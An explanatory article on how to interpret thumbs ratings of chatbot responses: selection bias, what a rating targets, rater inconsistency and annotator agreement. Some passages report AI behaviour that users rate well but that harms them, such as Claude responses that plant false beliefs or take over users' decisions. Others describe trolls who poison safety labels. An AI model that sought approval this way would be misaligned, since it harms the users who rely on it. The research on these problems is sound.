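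Their preferred method adds rough assumptions about users, including that dissatisfied ones are about 2.5 times as likely to rate. This reduced the error from 36 points to about 8, with a wide 95% interval of 38% to 72%. But when satisfaction didn't affect whether simulated users rated, the method was 12.5 points off, worse than leaving the ratings uncorrected. In the 70% example, where satisfied users rate more, correcting by a fixed factor of 2.5 would move the estimate from 85% to 93%, further from the truth.

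Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that a developer can set this factor from the counts of thumbs up and thumbs down by assuming that about half of all responses are good. If the developer treats the resulting factor as exact, the estimated share of good responses is always 50%. Morandi and Viswanathan avoid this by treating the factor as a loose guess, but the developer still needs some knowledge of response quality from outside the log.

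Developers can also build a correction into a reward model. Wang, Yang and colleagues do this in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026), for products that record only positive signals, such as copying an answer. They note that users may copy good answers to factual questions but rarely copy open-ended conversation, however much they enjoyed it, so their method estimates both the chance that a user liked a response and the chance that they would act on that opinion. They prove that the method is unbiased if both estimates are right. That condition is hard to meet, because a thumbs-up rate of 0.084% could mean that users liked 70% of responses and rated 0.12% of those, or that they liked 35% and rated 0.24%. Their tests, too, used simulated feedback.

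### Paying for labels on unrated turns

The most direct remedy is to pay people to judge a random sample of unrated turns. When 99.9% of turns are unrated, this is practically a random sample of all turns, so about 323 labels again give a margin of error of five percentage points.

Meng advises giving small, high-quality sources far more weight than their size suggests. In the 70% example, the best way to combine the log with 100 correct, randomly sampled labels would be to give the labels about 91% of the weight, even if the log held a million ratings.

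Besides the fee, this requires letting people read private conversations. Chatterji and colleagues had language models classify ChatGPT messages so that no researcher would see them. The sample may also be incomplete, because users who opted out of training may have agreed to share only the conversations they rated.

Paid judges may also disagree with users about what counts as good. If quality is 70% by the judges' labels and 85% by the thumbs ratings, the gap could come from selection, disagreement or both. Having the judges also label some rated turns would help separate the two.

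If disagreement is small, the developer can use the labels to estimate how much more often satisfied users rate than dissatisfied ones. A result of 70%, give or take five points, implies a ratio between about 1.9 and 3.0 in the example. The developer could use that ratio to correct later logs, much as Meng proposes for elections, but would need a new estimate whenever the product changed how it collects feedback, as ChatGPT did between 2023 and 2024.

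## What a thumbs rating refers to

A developer who has corrected for the missing turns still has to interpret the remaining ratings. A thumbs down usually means that a user was unhappy. It doesn't show whether they disliked this response or the whole conversation, whether the problem was the facts or the tone, or whether they had tried the answer yet. Users rate by clicking an icon, without the guidelines that settle most of these points for paid annotators.

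### Which turn the user is judging

Suppose a user spends six turns getting a cover letter right, then writes "thanks, that's perfect". The model replies "You're welcome, good luck with the application!", and the user gives that reply a thumbs up. The log records the rating for that reply alone, though the user probably meant it for the letter or the whole conversation.

Han and colleagues noticed this problem at Meta. They point out that feedback at the end of a long conversation may be due to the last response, an earlier response, or the user's own prompts. Their reward model was given up to ten turns of history along with each response, so when two responses come from different conversations, the higher score may reflect a more pleasant conversation rather than a better response.

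Researchers who use thumbs ratings have to decide whether a thumb rates a single message or the whole conversation up to that point. *Who's in Charge?* uses the second interpretation for thumbs on Claude's messages. That is reasonable for short conversations, but some conversations with Claude run to more than 100 exchanges, and the thumb may be far from the behaviour being studied. The choice also changes how much data there seems to be. Nam and colleagues report that conversations with Google's coding assistant averaged 5.7 turns. If rated conversations were of typical length, the 200 or so thumbs would cover 200 turns under the first interpretation and nearly 700 under the second.

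Users may also be judging the product. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a prototype feedback form with 13 eBay users. Even when a feature produced a single item, participants disagreed about whether the thumbs below it applied to that item or to the whole feature. When a feature produced text along with recommended listings, some thought the thumbs applied to the listings, some to both the listings and the text, and others to the whole feature. Placing the thumbs on top of a generated image made participants more likely to connect them with that image, but not everyone did.

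Thirteen people's reactions to imagined problems show that putting an icon next to a response doesn't guarantee that users will rate that response, but they can't show how common each interpretation is.

### What the user liked or disliked

A user asks whether dogs can eat grapes. After 20 seconds, the model correctly answers, in eight paragraphs, that grapes can poison dogs. The user gives a thumbs down. Perhaps the user wanted one sentence, got tired of waiting, or was annoyed that the page kept jumping as the text loaded. Or perhaps the user is upset because their dog has just eaten grapes. A developer who reads this rating as "wrong answer" could train the model to give a worse answer.

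Meta chose hearts as a training signal partly because it considered their sentiment unambiguous. A heart clearly expresses approval, but the user doesn't specify what they approve of. When Han and colleagues read responses that had received hearts, they typically found messages that were cheerful or encouraging, messages that seemed to end the conversation on a good note, and factual answers that users seemed to believe were correct.

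The reward model that Han and colleagues trained on this data predicted hearts fairly well. Given one response with a heart and one without, it scored the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time. Its scores were only weakly correlated with response length (0.10). The responses it scored highest were often warm, emotional farewells. But it was poor at separating factual from non-factual responses, and they concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

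One possible reason is that users who ask a factual question often can't tell whether the answer is right, so a confident wrong answer may get a heart as easily as a correct one. The reward model could also be the cause, because Meta built it on a fairly small language model, with 8 billion parameters, that may not have stored the relevant facts. Experts could help distinguish these explanations by checking factual answers with and without hearts. If the answers with hearts were right more often, hearts would contain some information about accuracy that the reward model had not learned.

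The reward model also sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because these rarely receive hearts. Han and colleagues tried to filter such cases out of the training data with a simple safety classifier, but this barely helped, so they relied on a separate reward model for safety. A thumbs down on a refusal is similarly hard to interpret, since it might mean that the model should have helped or that the user wanted something the model was right to withhold.

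Hearts seem to be related to satisfaction with the product. Han and colleagues compared users' reactions on their first day with whether they were still active in their second week. When the share of responses with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds of staying active were 8% higher. The same difference in the share with a thumbs up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in the share with a thumbs down with 7% lower odds. The analysis controlled for first-day usage, but friendly people may both give more hearts and be more likely to return. Users can also enjoy a chatbot and return to it even if its answers are inaccurate.

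### What the user compares the response with

A user who speaks no Polish might ask for a translation of a wedding toast and give it a thumbs up because it looks fluent and they had expected something much clumsier. A Polish guest at the wedding might then notice that the toast addresses the bride's grandparents far too casually. The user compared the translation with a modest expectation, whereas a professional translator would have compared it with the best toast they could write, so the two could rate it honestly and still disagree.

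Expectations also change over time, which makes approval rates from different years hard to compare. *Who's in Charge?* reports that Claude's monthly approval rate rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025. If users came to expect more in that time, the rise understates how much Claude improved. But the rise is hard to interpret as a measure of quality, because the mix of rated conversations changed too. Software development made up a shrinking share of them, and the paper suggests that better models may have led to fewer complaints about basic failures. Changing expectations are less of a problem in an A/B test, because both groups of users start with similar expectations.

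### Before or after acting on the answer

A user who has fallen out with their sister might ask a model for help writing to her. The model drafts a stern message, and the user likes it, gives it a thumbs up and sends it. The sister stops replying and the user regrets the message, but the thumbs up stays in the log. Even if the user returned to the conversation, they might be unable to change the rating, since Frik and colleagues found that many products don't let users edit or withdraw feedback.

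The largest study of this problem is *Who's in Charge?*, which researchers at Anthropic, the University of Toronto and ACS Research Group published in January 2026. They looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning those that could undermine a user's own judgement. They group these by whether the conversation could give the user false beliefs, the user hands moral judgements to Claude, or the user hands over personal decisions or actions. The sister's message could belong to the last group if the user left the decision to Claude.

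One version of Claude filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger version rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of the ratings checked against human labels were within one level of them. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a rating of "mild" is within one level of everything except "severe".

The researchers applied this method to their sample of rated interactions from October 2024 to November 2025, of which 79.8% had a thumbs up. For each of the three kinds of harm, conversations with moderate or severe potential for that harm had a higher thumbs-up rate than this baseline. The pattern held across topics.

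Some of the difference may come from timing. Approval and the share of flagged conversations both rose over the period, and the flagged share rose sharply around June 2025. From June to October 2025, approval averaged about 83%. Approval for typical flagged conversations from those months would therefore be about three points above the overall baseline, even if users liked them no better than other conversations from the same month. Comparing flagged and unflagged conversations within each month would remove this effect.

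The researchers then looked at conversations with signs that the harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had drafted. Approval was well below the baseline when users' value judgements or actions seemed to have been distorted, but still above it when users had adopted false beliefs. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, users like these conversations in the moment but, except in the case of false beliefs, tend to rate them poorly once they appear to have acted on them.

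That description slightly overstates the findings. The study compared different conversations, and no user rated the same advice before and after acting on it. The signs of harm also overlap with the ratings, because a user who writes that they regret sending a message is likely to press thumbs down, and one who thanks Claude for opening their eyes is likely to press thumbs up. The result for value judgements may also rest on very few cases. In a separate random sample of 1.5 million conversations, the researchers found no clear case of a distorted value judgement, and distorted actions in only about 270 (0.018%).

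Still, the study gives developers a good reason not to treat an immediate thumbs up as evidence of good personal advice. Most users who regret following advice probably never return to the conversation to report it, so the study is likely to miss many of them. A developer could learn more by asking a random sample of users a week later whether the advice worked.

### Comparing thumbs with the next message

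A user's next message can hint at what the thumb meant. Chatterji and colleagues used OpenAI's classifier to label the messages that followed about 60,000 rated ChatGPT responses as Good, Bad or Unknown. After a thumbs up, a Good message was 9.5 times as likely as a Bad one. After a thumbs down, Good and Bad messages were about equally likely.

Because thumbs up are so much more common, these figures imply that most of the Bad messages followed a thumbs up. Out of 100 ratings, 86 were thumbs up and 14 were thumbs down. If the classifier had labelled every message either Good or Bad, there would be

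86 / 10.5 ≈ 8 Bad messages after a thumbs up and
14 / 2 = 7 after a thumbs down.

The imbalance is greater in the real data. The Unknown messages split about evenly between thumbs up and thumbs down, so excluding them removes a much larger share of the 14 than of the 86.

Classifier errors could explain the whole mismatch. If every user who pressed thumbs down then complained, and every user who pressed thumbs up then expressed satisfaction, the classifier would be missing half of the complaints and mistaking about one in ten satisfied messages for a complaint. Those error rates are plausible because the classifier's agreement with human annotators was so low, with a kappa of 0.14 on 149 messages (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.27). It also labelled messages Bad somewhat less often than the annotators did, although it had done so more often on an earlier set of 46 messages.

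Some ratings could also be wrong, since some users press the wrong thumb or rate carelessly. But a thumbs down and a Good message can both be accurate. The dog owner might dislike the eight paragraphs and still write "ok thanks, what about raisins?" Another user might thank the model for a script, then press thumbs down an hour later when the script has failed. The study didn't require the rating to come before the message. It also left out ratings on a conversation's last turn, so it may have missed the unhappiest users, who pressed thumbs down and gave up.

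The difference between 9.5 to 1 and 1 to 1 is too large for either signal to be pure noise. The classifier probably causes more of the mismatch than the ratings do, because even the human annotators barely agreed. A better test would be to have people read a few hundred of the thumbs-down conversations in full.

OpenAI's comparison would be hard to repeat on smaller products. Based on Nam and colleagues' figures, only about 16 turns in Google's coding assistant would have both a thumbs rating and sentiment in the next message if the two were unrelated.

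### Reason menus and comment boxes

Asking users why they pressed a thumb is a more direct approach. Frik and colleagues examined 40 popular products with generative AI features, 32 of which collected feedback. The usual design was a pair of thumbs, often followed by a menu of reasons, a comment box or both. Their published examples, including the forms for Claude and Google's AI Overviews, date from March 2025, so the details may have changed.

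Menus are most helpful for finding out what a user disliked about a response. All the menus that Frik and colleagues examined covered matters such as relevance, accuracy and tone, but only some covered harm, bias or offensive content. Some products had a separate way to report serious problems. In the tests with eBay users, some participants who had to report a harmful response or a technical fault first looked for a report button or customer support instead of using the thumbs. A low number of thumbs down for harmful content may therefore mean only that users reported it elsewhere.

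Products ask for details less often after a thumbs up than after a thumbs down. In ChatGPT, a menu that appeared only after a thumbs down could collect reasons for at most 14% of the ratings, even if every user filled it in.

The reasons can be hard to interpret. Frik and colleagues asked 24 eBay employees to each evaluate the feedback forms of three products, from a set of 12. The employees had trouble telling "irrelevant" from "inaccurate", and they found several labels unclear or full of jargon. The eBay users mostly took "unsafe" to mean physically dangerous, so a developer who counted "unsafe" ratings to measure online harassment would probably underestimate it.

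Counts of reasons can also be too low because users may give only one. Some menus allow only one choice. The prototype allowed several, but most participants weren't sure of this or assumed they could choose only one. A user who finds a response both wrong and too long may therefore report only that it is wrong, and the developer would underestimate how many users dislike long responses.

A developer also can't assume that users who skip the menu had the same reasons as those who fill it in. Several participants saw no need to choose a reason because they thought a thumbs down was enough to show that a response wasn't what they wanted. If real users do the same, ratings without a reason will more often mean "not what I wanted", and less often refer to a specific fault, than ratings with one.

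Comment boxes let users explain which turn they mean and what was wrong with it. But when the wording was "any other feedback", some participants thought the box was only for problems missing from the menu, so their comments could describe a different problem from the one they chose there. Most participants preferred a form that named the feature the feedback was about. Naming the feature may also reduce confusion about whether the feedback concerns the response or the product.

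Menus and comment boxes provide little information about what standard the user had in mind or how the user felt after acting on the answer. Users can mention these things in a comment, but only if they think to, and most forms appear right after the user presses the thumb, when they may not have acted on the answer yet.

### Coding a sample of ratings

A developer can find out how serious these ambiguities are in a particular log by having people read some of the rated turns. One workable procedure is this:

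1. Draw separate random samples of thumbs up and thumbs down, perhaps 200 of each. A single sample of 400 from a log like ChatGPT's would contain only about 56 thumbs down.
2. Show two coders the whole conversation, including any messages after the rated response, but hide the user's menu choice and comment.
3. Ask each coder to record which part the user was judging (this response, an earlier one, the whole conversation or the product) and which property (accuracy, tone, length, a refusal, speed, the interface or something else). The coder should also note any sign that the user had already acted on the answer, or of what the user had expected.
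4. Require the coder to point to something in the conversation that supports each code. If there is nothing, the code is "cannot determine". A wrong answer followed by a thumbs down isn't enough, since the user may not have noticed the mistake.
5. Compare the two coders' answers, and count a rating as undetermined if they still disagree after discussing it.
6. Reveal the menu choices and comments, and check how often they match the codes. If they rarely match, the coders were probably guessing, even where they felt sure.

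A language model could code a larger sample, but the developer should first test it against the human coders, because OpenAI's classifier did poorly on a simpler task. The feedback form should also tell users that people may read their conversations. Many participants in Frik and colleagues' tests expected the company to receive the conversation along with a thumbs down, but one was unhappy about it.

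Suppose the coders can't determine the target of 140 of the 200 thumbs up and 80 of the 200 thumbs down. These figures are invented, but thumbs up are likely to be harder to code because satisfied users explain themselves less. If 86% of all ratings are thumbs up, the undetermined share of the whole log is

0.86 × 0.70 + 0.14 × 0.40 ≈ 0.66,

or 66%, with a 95% margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points.

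The developer should report the share of undetermined ratings and keep those ratings in the total in any other calculation. If 50 of 200 thumbs down are clearly about accuracy, 70 are clearly about something else, and 80 are undetermined, then accuracy could be the reason for anywhere from 25% to 65% of them. Dropping the undetermined ratings would give a single figure of 42%, which is right only if accuracy was the reason for the same share of the undetermined ratings as of the others.

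## Measuring how consistent raters are

A user asks for a packing list for a week of hiking in Norway, finds it decent, and presses thumbs up. Another hiker might have pressed thumbs down, and so might the same user a week later. The less consistent users are, the less a developer can learn from a single rating, even when it is clear which response the user was rating.

### Four sources of inconsistency

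People can change their minds about a response. The hiker may be in a better mood on Tuesday than on Monday, or notice on a second reading that the list leaves out rain trousers. Such changes matter most when the rater was nearly indifferent at first.

Users also have different thresholds for a thumbs up, so two people who like a response equally may rate it differently. Each would give the same rating again a week later, so asking the same person twice won't reveal this difference.

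Other users click carelessly, hitting the wrong icon or pressing either thumb to dismiss a prompt. Some deliberately rate bad responses up or good ones down, to mislead the developer or to see what happens.

Averaging many ratings evens out changes of mind. If hikers like a packing list on four days out of five, about 80% of a large number of ratings will be positive, which fairly reflects mild approval. Differences in strictness between users also average out, as long as every topic and model version gets a similar mix of strict and lenient users. But if programmers are stricter than hikers, answers about code will get worse ratings than equally good packing lists, no matter how many ratings are collected.

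Careless and malicious ratings move the average itself. Suppose 86% of rated responses deserve a thumbs up, but 10% of ratings are coin tosses. The log will then show

0.9 × 0.86 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.824,

or 82.4% approval. If nobody were careless but users deliberately reversed 5% of ratings, it would show

0.95 × 0.86 + 0.05 × 0.14 = 0.824.

The developer can't distinguish these two situations from the average alone, and collecting more ratings won't correct either. Random ratings affect an A/B test less. If 10% of the ratings of both versions are random, a real gap of five points shrinks to 4.5, and the better version still tends to win. But a group of raters that targets one version or one topic could reverse the result.

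### Why ordinary logs do not reveal the flip rate

If a share p of rated responses deserve a thumbs up and users press the wrong thumb with probability ρ, the share of thumbs up in the log is

p(1 − ρ) + (1 − p)ρ.

A log with 80% thumbs up fits p = 0.8 with no errors, p = 0.875 with a flip rate of 10%, or p = 1 with a flip rate of 20%.

Two ratings of the same response would help separate these cases, but chat logs contain almost no such pairs because the model writes each response for one user, who rates it at most once. Paid datasets seldom include repeat ratings either. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that the same person rarely rates an output twice in widely used preference datasets.

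A developer therefore has to create the repeats. One way is to pick rated turns at random, show users the old conversation with their earlier thumb hidden, and ask for a new rating. If their errors are independent and equally likely in both directions, the two ratings will agree with probability

a = (1 − ρ)² + ρ²,

which the developer can solve for ρ. The delay affects what the test measures. Asking again within seconds mostly catches slips of the finger, while asking after a week also catches changes of mind. By then the hiker may be back from Norway with wet legs, and a thumbs down would reflect new information, not inconsistency.

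The other way is to show one response to several users. This also picks up differences in thresholds and tastes.

### Asking the same person twice

Research on recommender systems offers some evidence that raters are consistent. In the Yahoo radio study described earlier, listeners who had chosen to rate a song mostly gave it a similar rating in a later survey. Songs are probably easier to rate consistently than chatbot responses, since a listener may know a song well and have a settled opinion of it, while a chatbot user often reads an answer once, for a purpose that may no longer matter a week later. On the other hand, the radio listeners used a five-point scale, which can record small changes of opinion that wouldn't turn a thumbs up into a thumbs down.

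*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports the closest test with chatbot users. Participants compared two responses to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to personal details about them and one without. Three days later, ten participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response as before in 51 of 75 cases (68%). They repeated their choice 74% of the time when they had first called a response "much better", and 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better", which is not far above the 50% expected by chance.

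Putting a = 0.68 into the formula gives ρ = 0.2, so about one choice in five would differ from the one the person usually makes. This estimate is rough because, with 75 comparisons, the margin of error on the 68% is about 11 points, and it is larger if some of the ten people were much steadier than others. Participants could also answer "about the same", which they did in 18% of the study's main judgements. Switching to that answer on a return visit seems to count as a change, so the 24 changed answers were probably not all reversals.

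Thumbs ratings could be more consistent than this, because people who bother to press a thumb probably feel more strongly than participants working through a list. The "much better" choices, which imply a flip rate of about 15%, may be the fairer comparison. But this is a guess, because nobody in the study gave thumbs ratings. A developer could check by collecting about 335 repeated thumbs ratings, enough to estimate an agreement rate near 68% to within five percentage points.

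A much larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. 404 people completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session, with the order of the patients and their details shuffled. On average, people departed from their own usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs.

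Those figures understate how erratic the answers were. The "usual answer" is whichever one a person gave more often, so even someone who answered six times by tossing a coin would depart from it only about 34% of the time. The 20% rate on the hard choices is more than half of that. The participants were also careful, because Keswani and colleagues had already excluded everyone who failed an attention check.

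Attention checks can help show whether inconsistency comes from carelessness. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators judged how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. Some pairs were identical, and annotators gave these the top score in 46 of 48 judgements, so they were evidently paying attention. But when they saw ordinary pairs again after a long delay, in reverse order, they repeated their overall score in 16 of 24 cases, and the average change was a third of a point. Judging similarity is a different task from judging quality, but the result suggests that even attentive people are inconsistent when a judgement is close.

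### Giving one response to several people

In PRISM, a public dataset of chatbot responses scored by participants, the same participant occasionally happened to score nearly identical exchanges. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 such pairs, and in 136 of them (20%) the scores differed by at least 15 points on a scale of about 100. One participant gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

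The participant probably scored all three greetings at the same point in the conversation, although the scores are described as coming from separate occasions. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) reports that exact duplicates arose when two or more models gave identical responses to one prompt. The different scores therefore look more like careless or arbitrary scoring than a change of mind. They also don't translate directly into a flip rate for thumbs. Another participant scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and 54, which would flip a thumb only if that person's threshold lay between the two scores.

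The dataset also includes 40 cases in which at least two participants scored exactly the same response to the same prompt. Their scores varied more than the scores one participant gave to duplicates. This suggests that individual inconsistency doesn't fully explain why people disagree, and that they may also have different thresholds or tastes. However, the sample is small, and exact matches are probably most common for short, generic prompts.

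A developer could run this test on purpose by storing one response to a common opening message and serving it to everyone who sends that message. If only 0.1% of viewers rate voluntarily, it takes about 2,000 viewers to get two ratings, so the developer would have to ask users to rate the response. Kappa is a better measure than raw agreement because it corrects for agreement by chance. If 86% of ratings are thumbs up, two users who rated at random in that proportion would agree 76% of the time.

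Running both tests helps show why users disagree. If users agree with their own earlier ratings 90% of the time but with each other only 80% of the time, differences in thresholds or tastes probably account for much of the gap, because carelessness lowers both figures.

### Ratings and comparisons of the same responses

A person who rates two responses separately might be expected to give the higher rating to whichever one they would choose side by side. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested something close to this with crowdworkers. One group of 13 workers scored single responses from 1 to 7. Another group of 13 compared pairs of the same responses and could call them equal. The researchers combined three workers' answers for each item, then checked whether the scores implied the same preference as the direct comparison. The results for 500 pairs were:

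| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: first better | Comparison: second better |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scores equal** | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| **First scored higher** | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| **Second scored higher** | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two methods agreed on 40.6% of pairs. Given how often each method gave each result, they would agree on about 33% by chance, so kappa is only 0.11.

In most of the mismatches, one method produced a tie and the other a preference. The two methods produced opposite preferences in 14.2% of pairs. When both produced a preference, they matched about two-thirds of the time.

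It is also unclear how much of the mismatch comes from the method, since different people did the two tasks. Bansal and colleagues separately measured how often a fourth worker agreed with three others on the direct comparisons, giving half a point when only one side called a tie, and got 62.7%. Scoring the table the same way gives 63.1%, so switching from comparisons to ratings produced about as much disagreement as switching to another worker. The method probably still makes some difference, because two groups' combined answers should agree more often than one person's answers agree with a group's.

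Some workers' explanations also support this. For one pair, workers who compared the responses preferred the dense one and found the other dull, while workers who scored them separately marked the dense one down for not following the instructions. Even when annotators scored both responses together on the seven-point scale, the preferences implied by their scores differed from those implied by the separate scores for 58% of pairs.

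Thumbs ratings would produce many more ties than a seven-point scale. About 80% of the responses in this experiment scored above the midpoint. If each response had an independent 80% chance of a thumbs up, both responses would get the same thumb in 68% of pairs, which would imply no preference between them.

The evaluation method also affected how much a model seemed to improve. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, both supplied by GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people compared the chosen responses directly with those of a reference model, the win rate was 11.2 percentage points higher than the original model's with the comparison-trained reward model and 5.3 points higher with the score-trained one. When people scored responses one at a time, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points. A developer who switches from thumbs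 to comparisons between two releases could therefore mistake the effect of the new method for a change in quality.

### Hostile users of BlenderBot

Many people who tried BlenderBot 3, Meta's 2022 chatbot, insulted it or tried to make it say something offensive. Xu and colleagues classed a conversation as adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages. About 26% of conversations met that definition, and the paper's figures imply that they contained about 20% of the thumbs ratings.

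About 48% of the thumbs in these conversations were thumbs up, compared with 52% in other conversations, and Xu and colleagues concluded that much of the feedback was probably genuine. Someone who swears at a chatbot can still give an honest thumbs down to a nonsensical answer. Excluding users for bad language would discard many honest ratings and would miss a polite user who always gives the opposite of their real rating.

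Xu and colleagues instead looked for users whose ratings were hard to predict. They trained a model on some of the thumbs ratings, used it to predict the rest, and dropped all ratings from users who disagreed with the predictions too often. A reward model trained on the remaining ratings was 82.0% accurate, up from 80.7%, on examples that three paid workers had labelled unanimously. The small gain could mean that few users were unreliable, or that the filter missed many who were.

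Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) introduced the filter in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* and tested it on simulated "trolls". They took 200 messages that paid workers had labelled safe or unsafe, assigned about ten to each imaginary user, and turned half the users into trolls. When all users were honest, a classifier trained on the labels misclassified 4% of test messages. The error rate rose to 31% when the trolls reversed 80% of their labels, but only to 16% when they labelled 80% of their messages at random, because a random label is right half the time.

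The filter version that worked best against these two groups removed suspicious users first, then suspicious labels from everyone else. It cut errors to 12% and 8%. But against the trolls who reversed labels, only 54% of the examples it removed came from trolls. It also failed against trolls who submitted nothing but subtly unsafe messages and marked them all safe. Errors were 28% with the filter and 21% without it. Ju and colleagues note that the training data had no correctly labelled examples of such messages. A group of users could defeat a thumbs filter in the same way by giving false ratings on a topic that few others rated.

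They also tried the approach on 527 real messages from BlenderBot 3 users, and bad messages were easier to find when all of a user's messages were considered together. Because this test used messages rather than ratings, it doesn't show how many thumbs ratings were dishonest.

### Estimating each user's attentiveness

The method that Cai and Li propose finds careless users without any repeated ratings, from their side-by-side choices between a stronger and a weaker model. As explained earlier, user j picks the stronger model's response with probability

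1/2 + η_j(μ − 1/2),

where μ is the probability for a fully attentive user and η_j is the attentiveness of user j, from 0 to 1.

The method fits η_j with expectation-maximization, an algorithm that alternates between estimating which group each user belongs to and updating its description of the groups. In an example with μ = 0.7, three users have each made 50 choices. Ana picked the stronger model 35 times, Ben 31 and Chloe 27.

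1. Start with a guess, for example that half of users are fully attentive (η = 1) and half are casual (η = 0.2). Attentive users should then pick the stronger model 70% of the time and casual ones 54%.
2. Calculate how well each record fits each group. Ana's is (0.70/0.54)³⁵ × (0.30/0.46)¹⁵ ≈ 14.5 times as likely if she is attentive, which makes the probability that she is attentive 14.5/15.5, or 94%. The same calculation gives 48% for Ben and 6% for Chloe.
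3. Update the groups, using these probabilities as weights. For the attentive group, the new η is the weighted number of stronger picks minus weaker picks, divided by (2μ − 1) times the weighted number of choices. This comes to 24.7/29.4, or 0.84. The casual group's η becomes 0.37, and the attentive share becomes 49%.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle. Then drop the users who are probably inattentive, either by setting a minimum η or by ranking users and keeping, say, the top 80%.

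The method needs many choices from each user, because after only ten it would be hard to tell a random user from an attentive one. A user who chooses by coin toss has a 17% chance of picking the stronger model at least seven times out of ten, while a fully attentive user with μ = 0.7 has a 65% chance.

Cai and Li tested the method entirely on simulated users. In their main experiments, 400 simulated users made 30 to 50 choices each. A reward model supplied the "attentive" choices, and coin tosses supplied the rest. Cai and Li then trained a chat model either on all the choices or only on those from the 80% of users ranked most attentive. Filtering raised the trained model's win rate against the original model from 63% to 67% in one setting, from 67% to 68% in another, and by six points in each of two more.

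These results show that the method works when users behave as its equation assumes, but not that real users behave that way. The reward model that stood in for attentive users also appears to have judged which trained model won, so the test partly measured how well filtering recovered that reward model's preferences. The two models in these experiments were also very unequal, with μ at about 0.98, and a company would be unlikely to want to show customers such poor responses just to check their attention. In a further test with μ = 0.74, filtering still raised the win rate from 60% to 64%, but with two equally good models it made no difference.

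If μ is the same for everyone and users have made equal numbers of choices, a developer can rank Ana above Ben and Ben above Chloe without knowing μ. In Cai and Li's simulations, replacing the true μ with a rough guess hardly affected how well the method picked out the more attentive half of users. But a developer who wants to keep everyone with η above 0.5 needs to know μ, because Ben's 62% implies an η of 0.6 if μ is 0.7 and 0.4 if μ is 0.8.

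Even if someone adapted the method to thumbs, it would need a long record of ratings from each user. At a rating rate of 0.1%, a typical user would take 50,000 turns to produce 50 ratings.

A more serious problem is that the method treats unusual taste as carelessness. A user might read every response closely but prefer short answers, which the weaker model writes, and so pick the stronger model only 52% of the time. With μ = 0.7, the estimated η is 0.02/0.2, or 0.1, and the developer drops this user's choices. If the user picked the stronger model 40% of the time, η would be −0.5, which the algorithm rounds up to zero. Cai and Li suggest letting μ vary between groups of users with different backgrounds. That would help with differences in taste between groups, such as chemists and poets, but not with differences within a group.

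Dropping inconsistent raters can also change the overall verdict. Ghafouri and colleagues studied people's ratings of how harmful various prompts were. The less consistent half gave ratings about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale, and filtering out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Before deleting a group of users, a developer could show some of them pairs they had already judged. Careless users will often contradict their earlier choices, while those with unusual but settled tastes mostly won't.

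## How reliable curated labels are

Paid annotators disagree with one another too. A developer can measure how often by giving the same item to several people, which is rarely possible with thumbs ratings. Published figures for this inter-rater agreement range from barely above chance to nearly perfect, and much of the variation comes from how researchers selected the labels before calculating agreement.

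### Agreement and kappa

Suppose two annotators, Priya and Tom, compare the same 100 pairs of responses to cooking questions and each choose the better one:

| | Tom chose the first | Tom chose the second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Priya chose the first** | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| **Priya chose the second** | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| **Total** | 55 | 45 | 100 |

They agree on 40 + 35 = 75 pairs. But they would agree on many pairs even if neither had read the responses. Priya chose the first response 50% of the time and Tom 55%, so chance alone would produce agreement on

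0.50 × 0.55 + 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.50,

or half of the pairs. Kappa measures how far they got from chance towards perfect agreement:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.50.

The same raw agreement gives a much lower kappa when one answer is far more common than the other. Suppose Priya and Tom instead mark 100 single responses as acceptable or not. Both accept 69 and both reject 6. Of the other 25, Priya alone accepts 12 and Tom alone accepts 13. They still agree 75% of the time, but because each accepts about four in five responses, chance would produce 70% agreement, and kappa is only 0.17.

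Raw agreement and kappa can diverge in real data. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged whether five models' answers were correct. The two measures differed most for the two weakest models, which got 14% and 17% of answers right. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) warns that kappa is unstable and uninformative by itself when nearly every item gets the same rating. In its example, two annotators scored the legal language in a model's output. Their averages were 4.9 and 4.8 out of 5, and they gave identical scores 89% of the time.

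For ratings on a scale, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which counts each disagreement by the square of its size. A gap of four points then counts 16 times as much as a gap of one:

weighted κ = 1 − (average squared gap between annotators) / (average squared gap expected by chance).

Weighted kappas tend to be higher than ordinary ones because they give partial credit for close labels, and annotators who don't match exactly are often close. A weighted kappa of 0.8 and an ordinary kappa of 0.5 could come from equally careful annotators.

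### Agreement among contractors in 2022

Ouyang and colleagues found that the contractors who had passed OpenAI's screening test agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a separate group who had not taken the test agreed 77.3% of the time. If ties were rare and each response was equally likely to win, kappa was about 0.45 for the screened group and 0.55 for the unscreened one. The test partly measured sensitivity to different groups' preferences and skill at spotting harmful responses. These traits may not make people agree more about ordinary requests.

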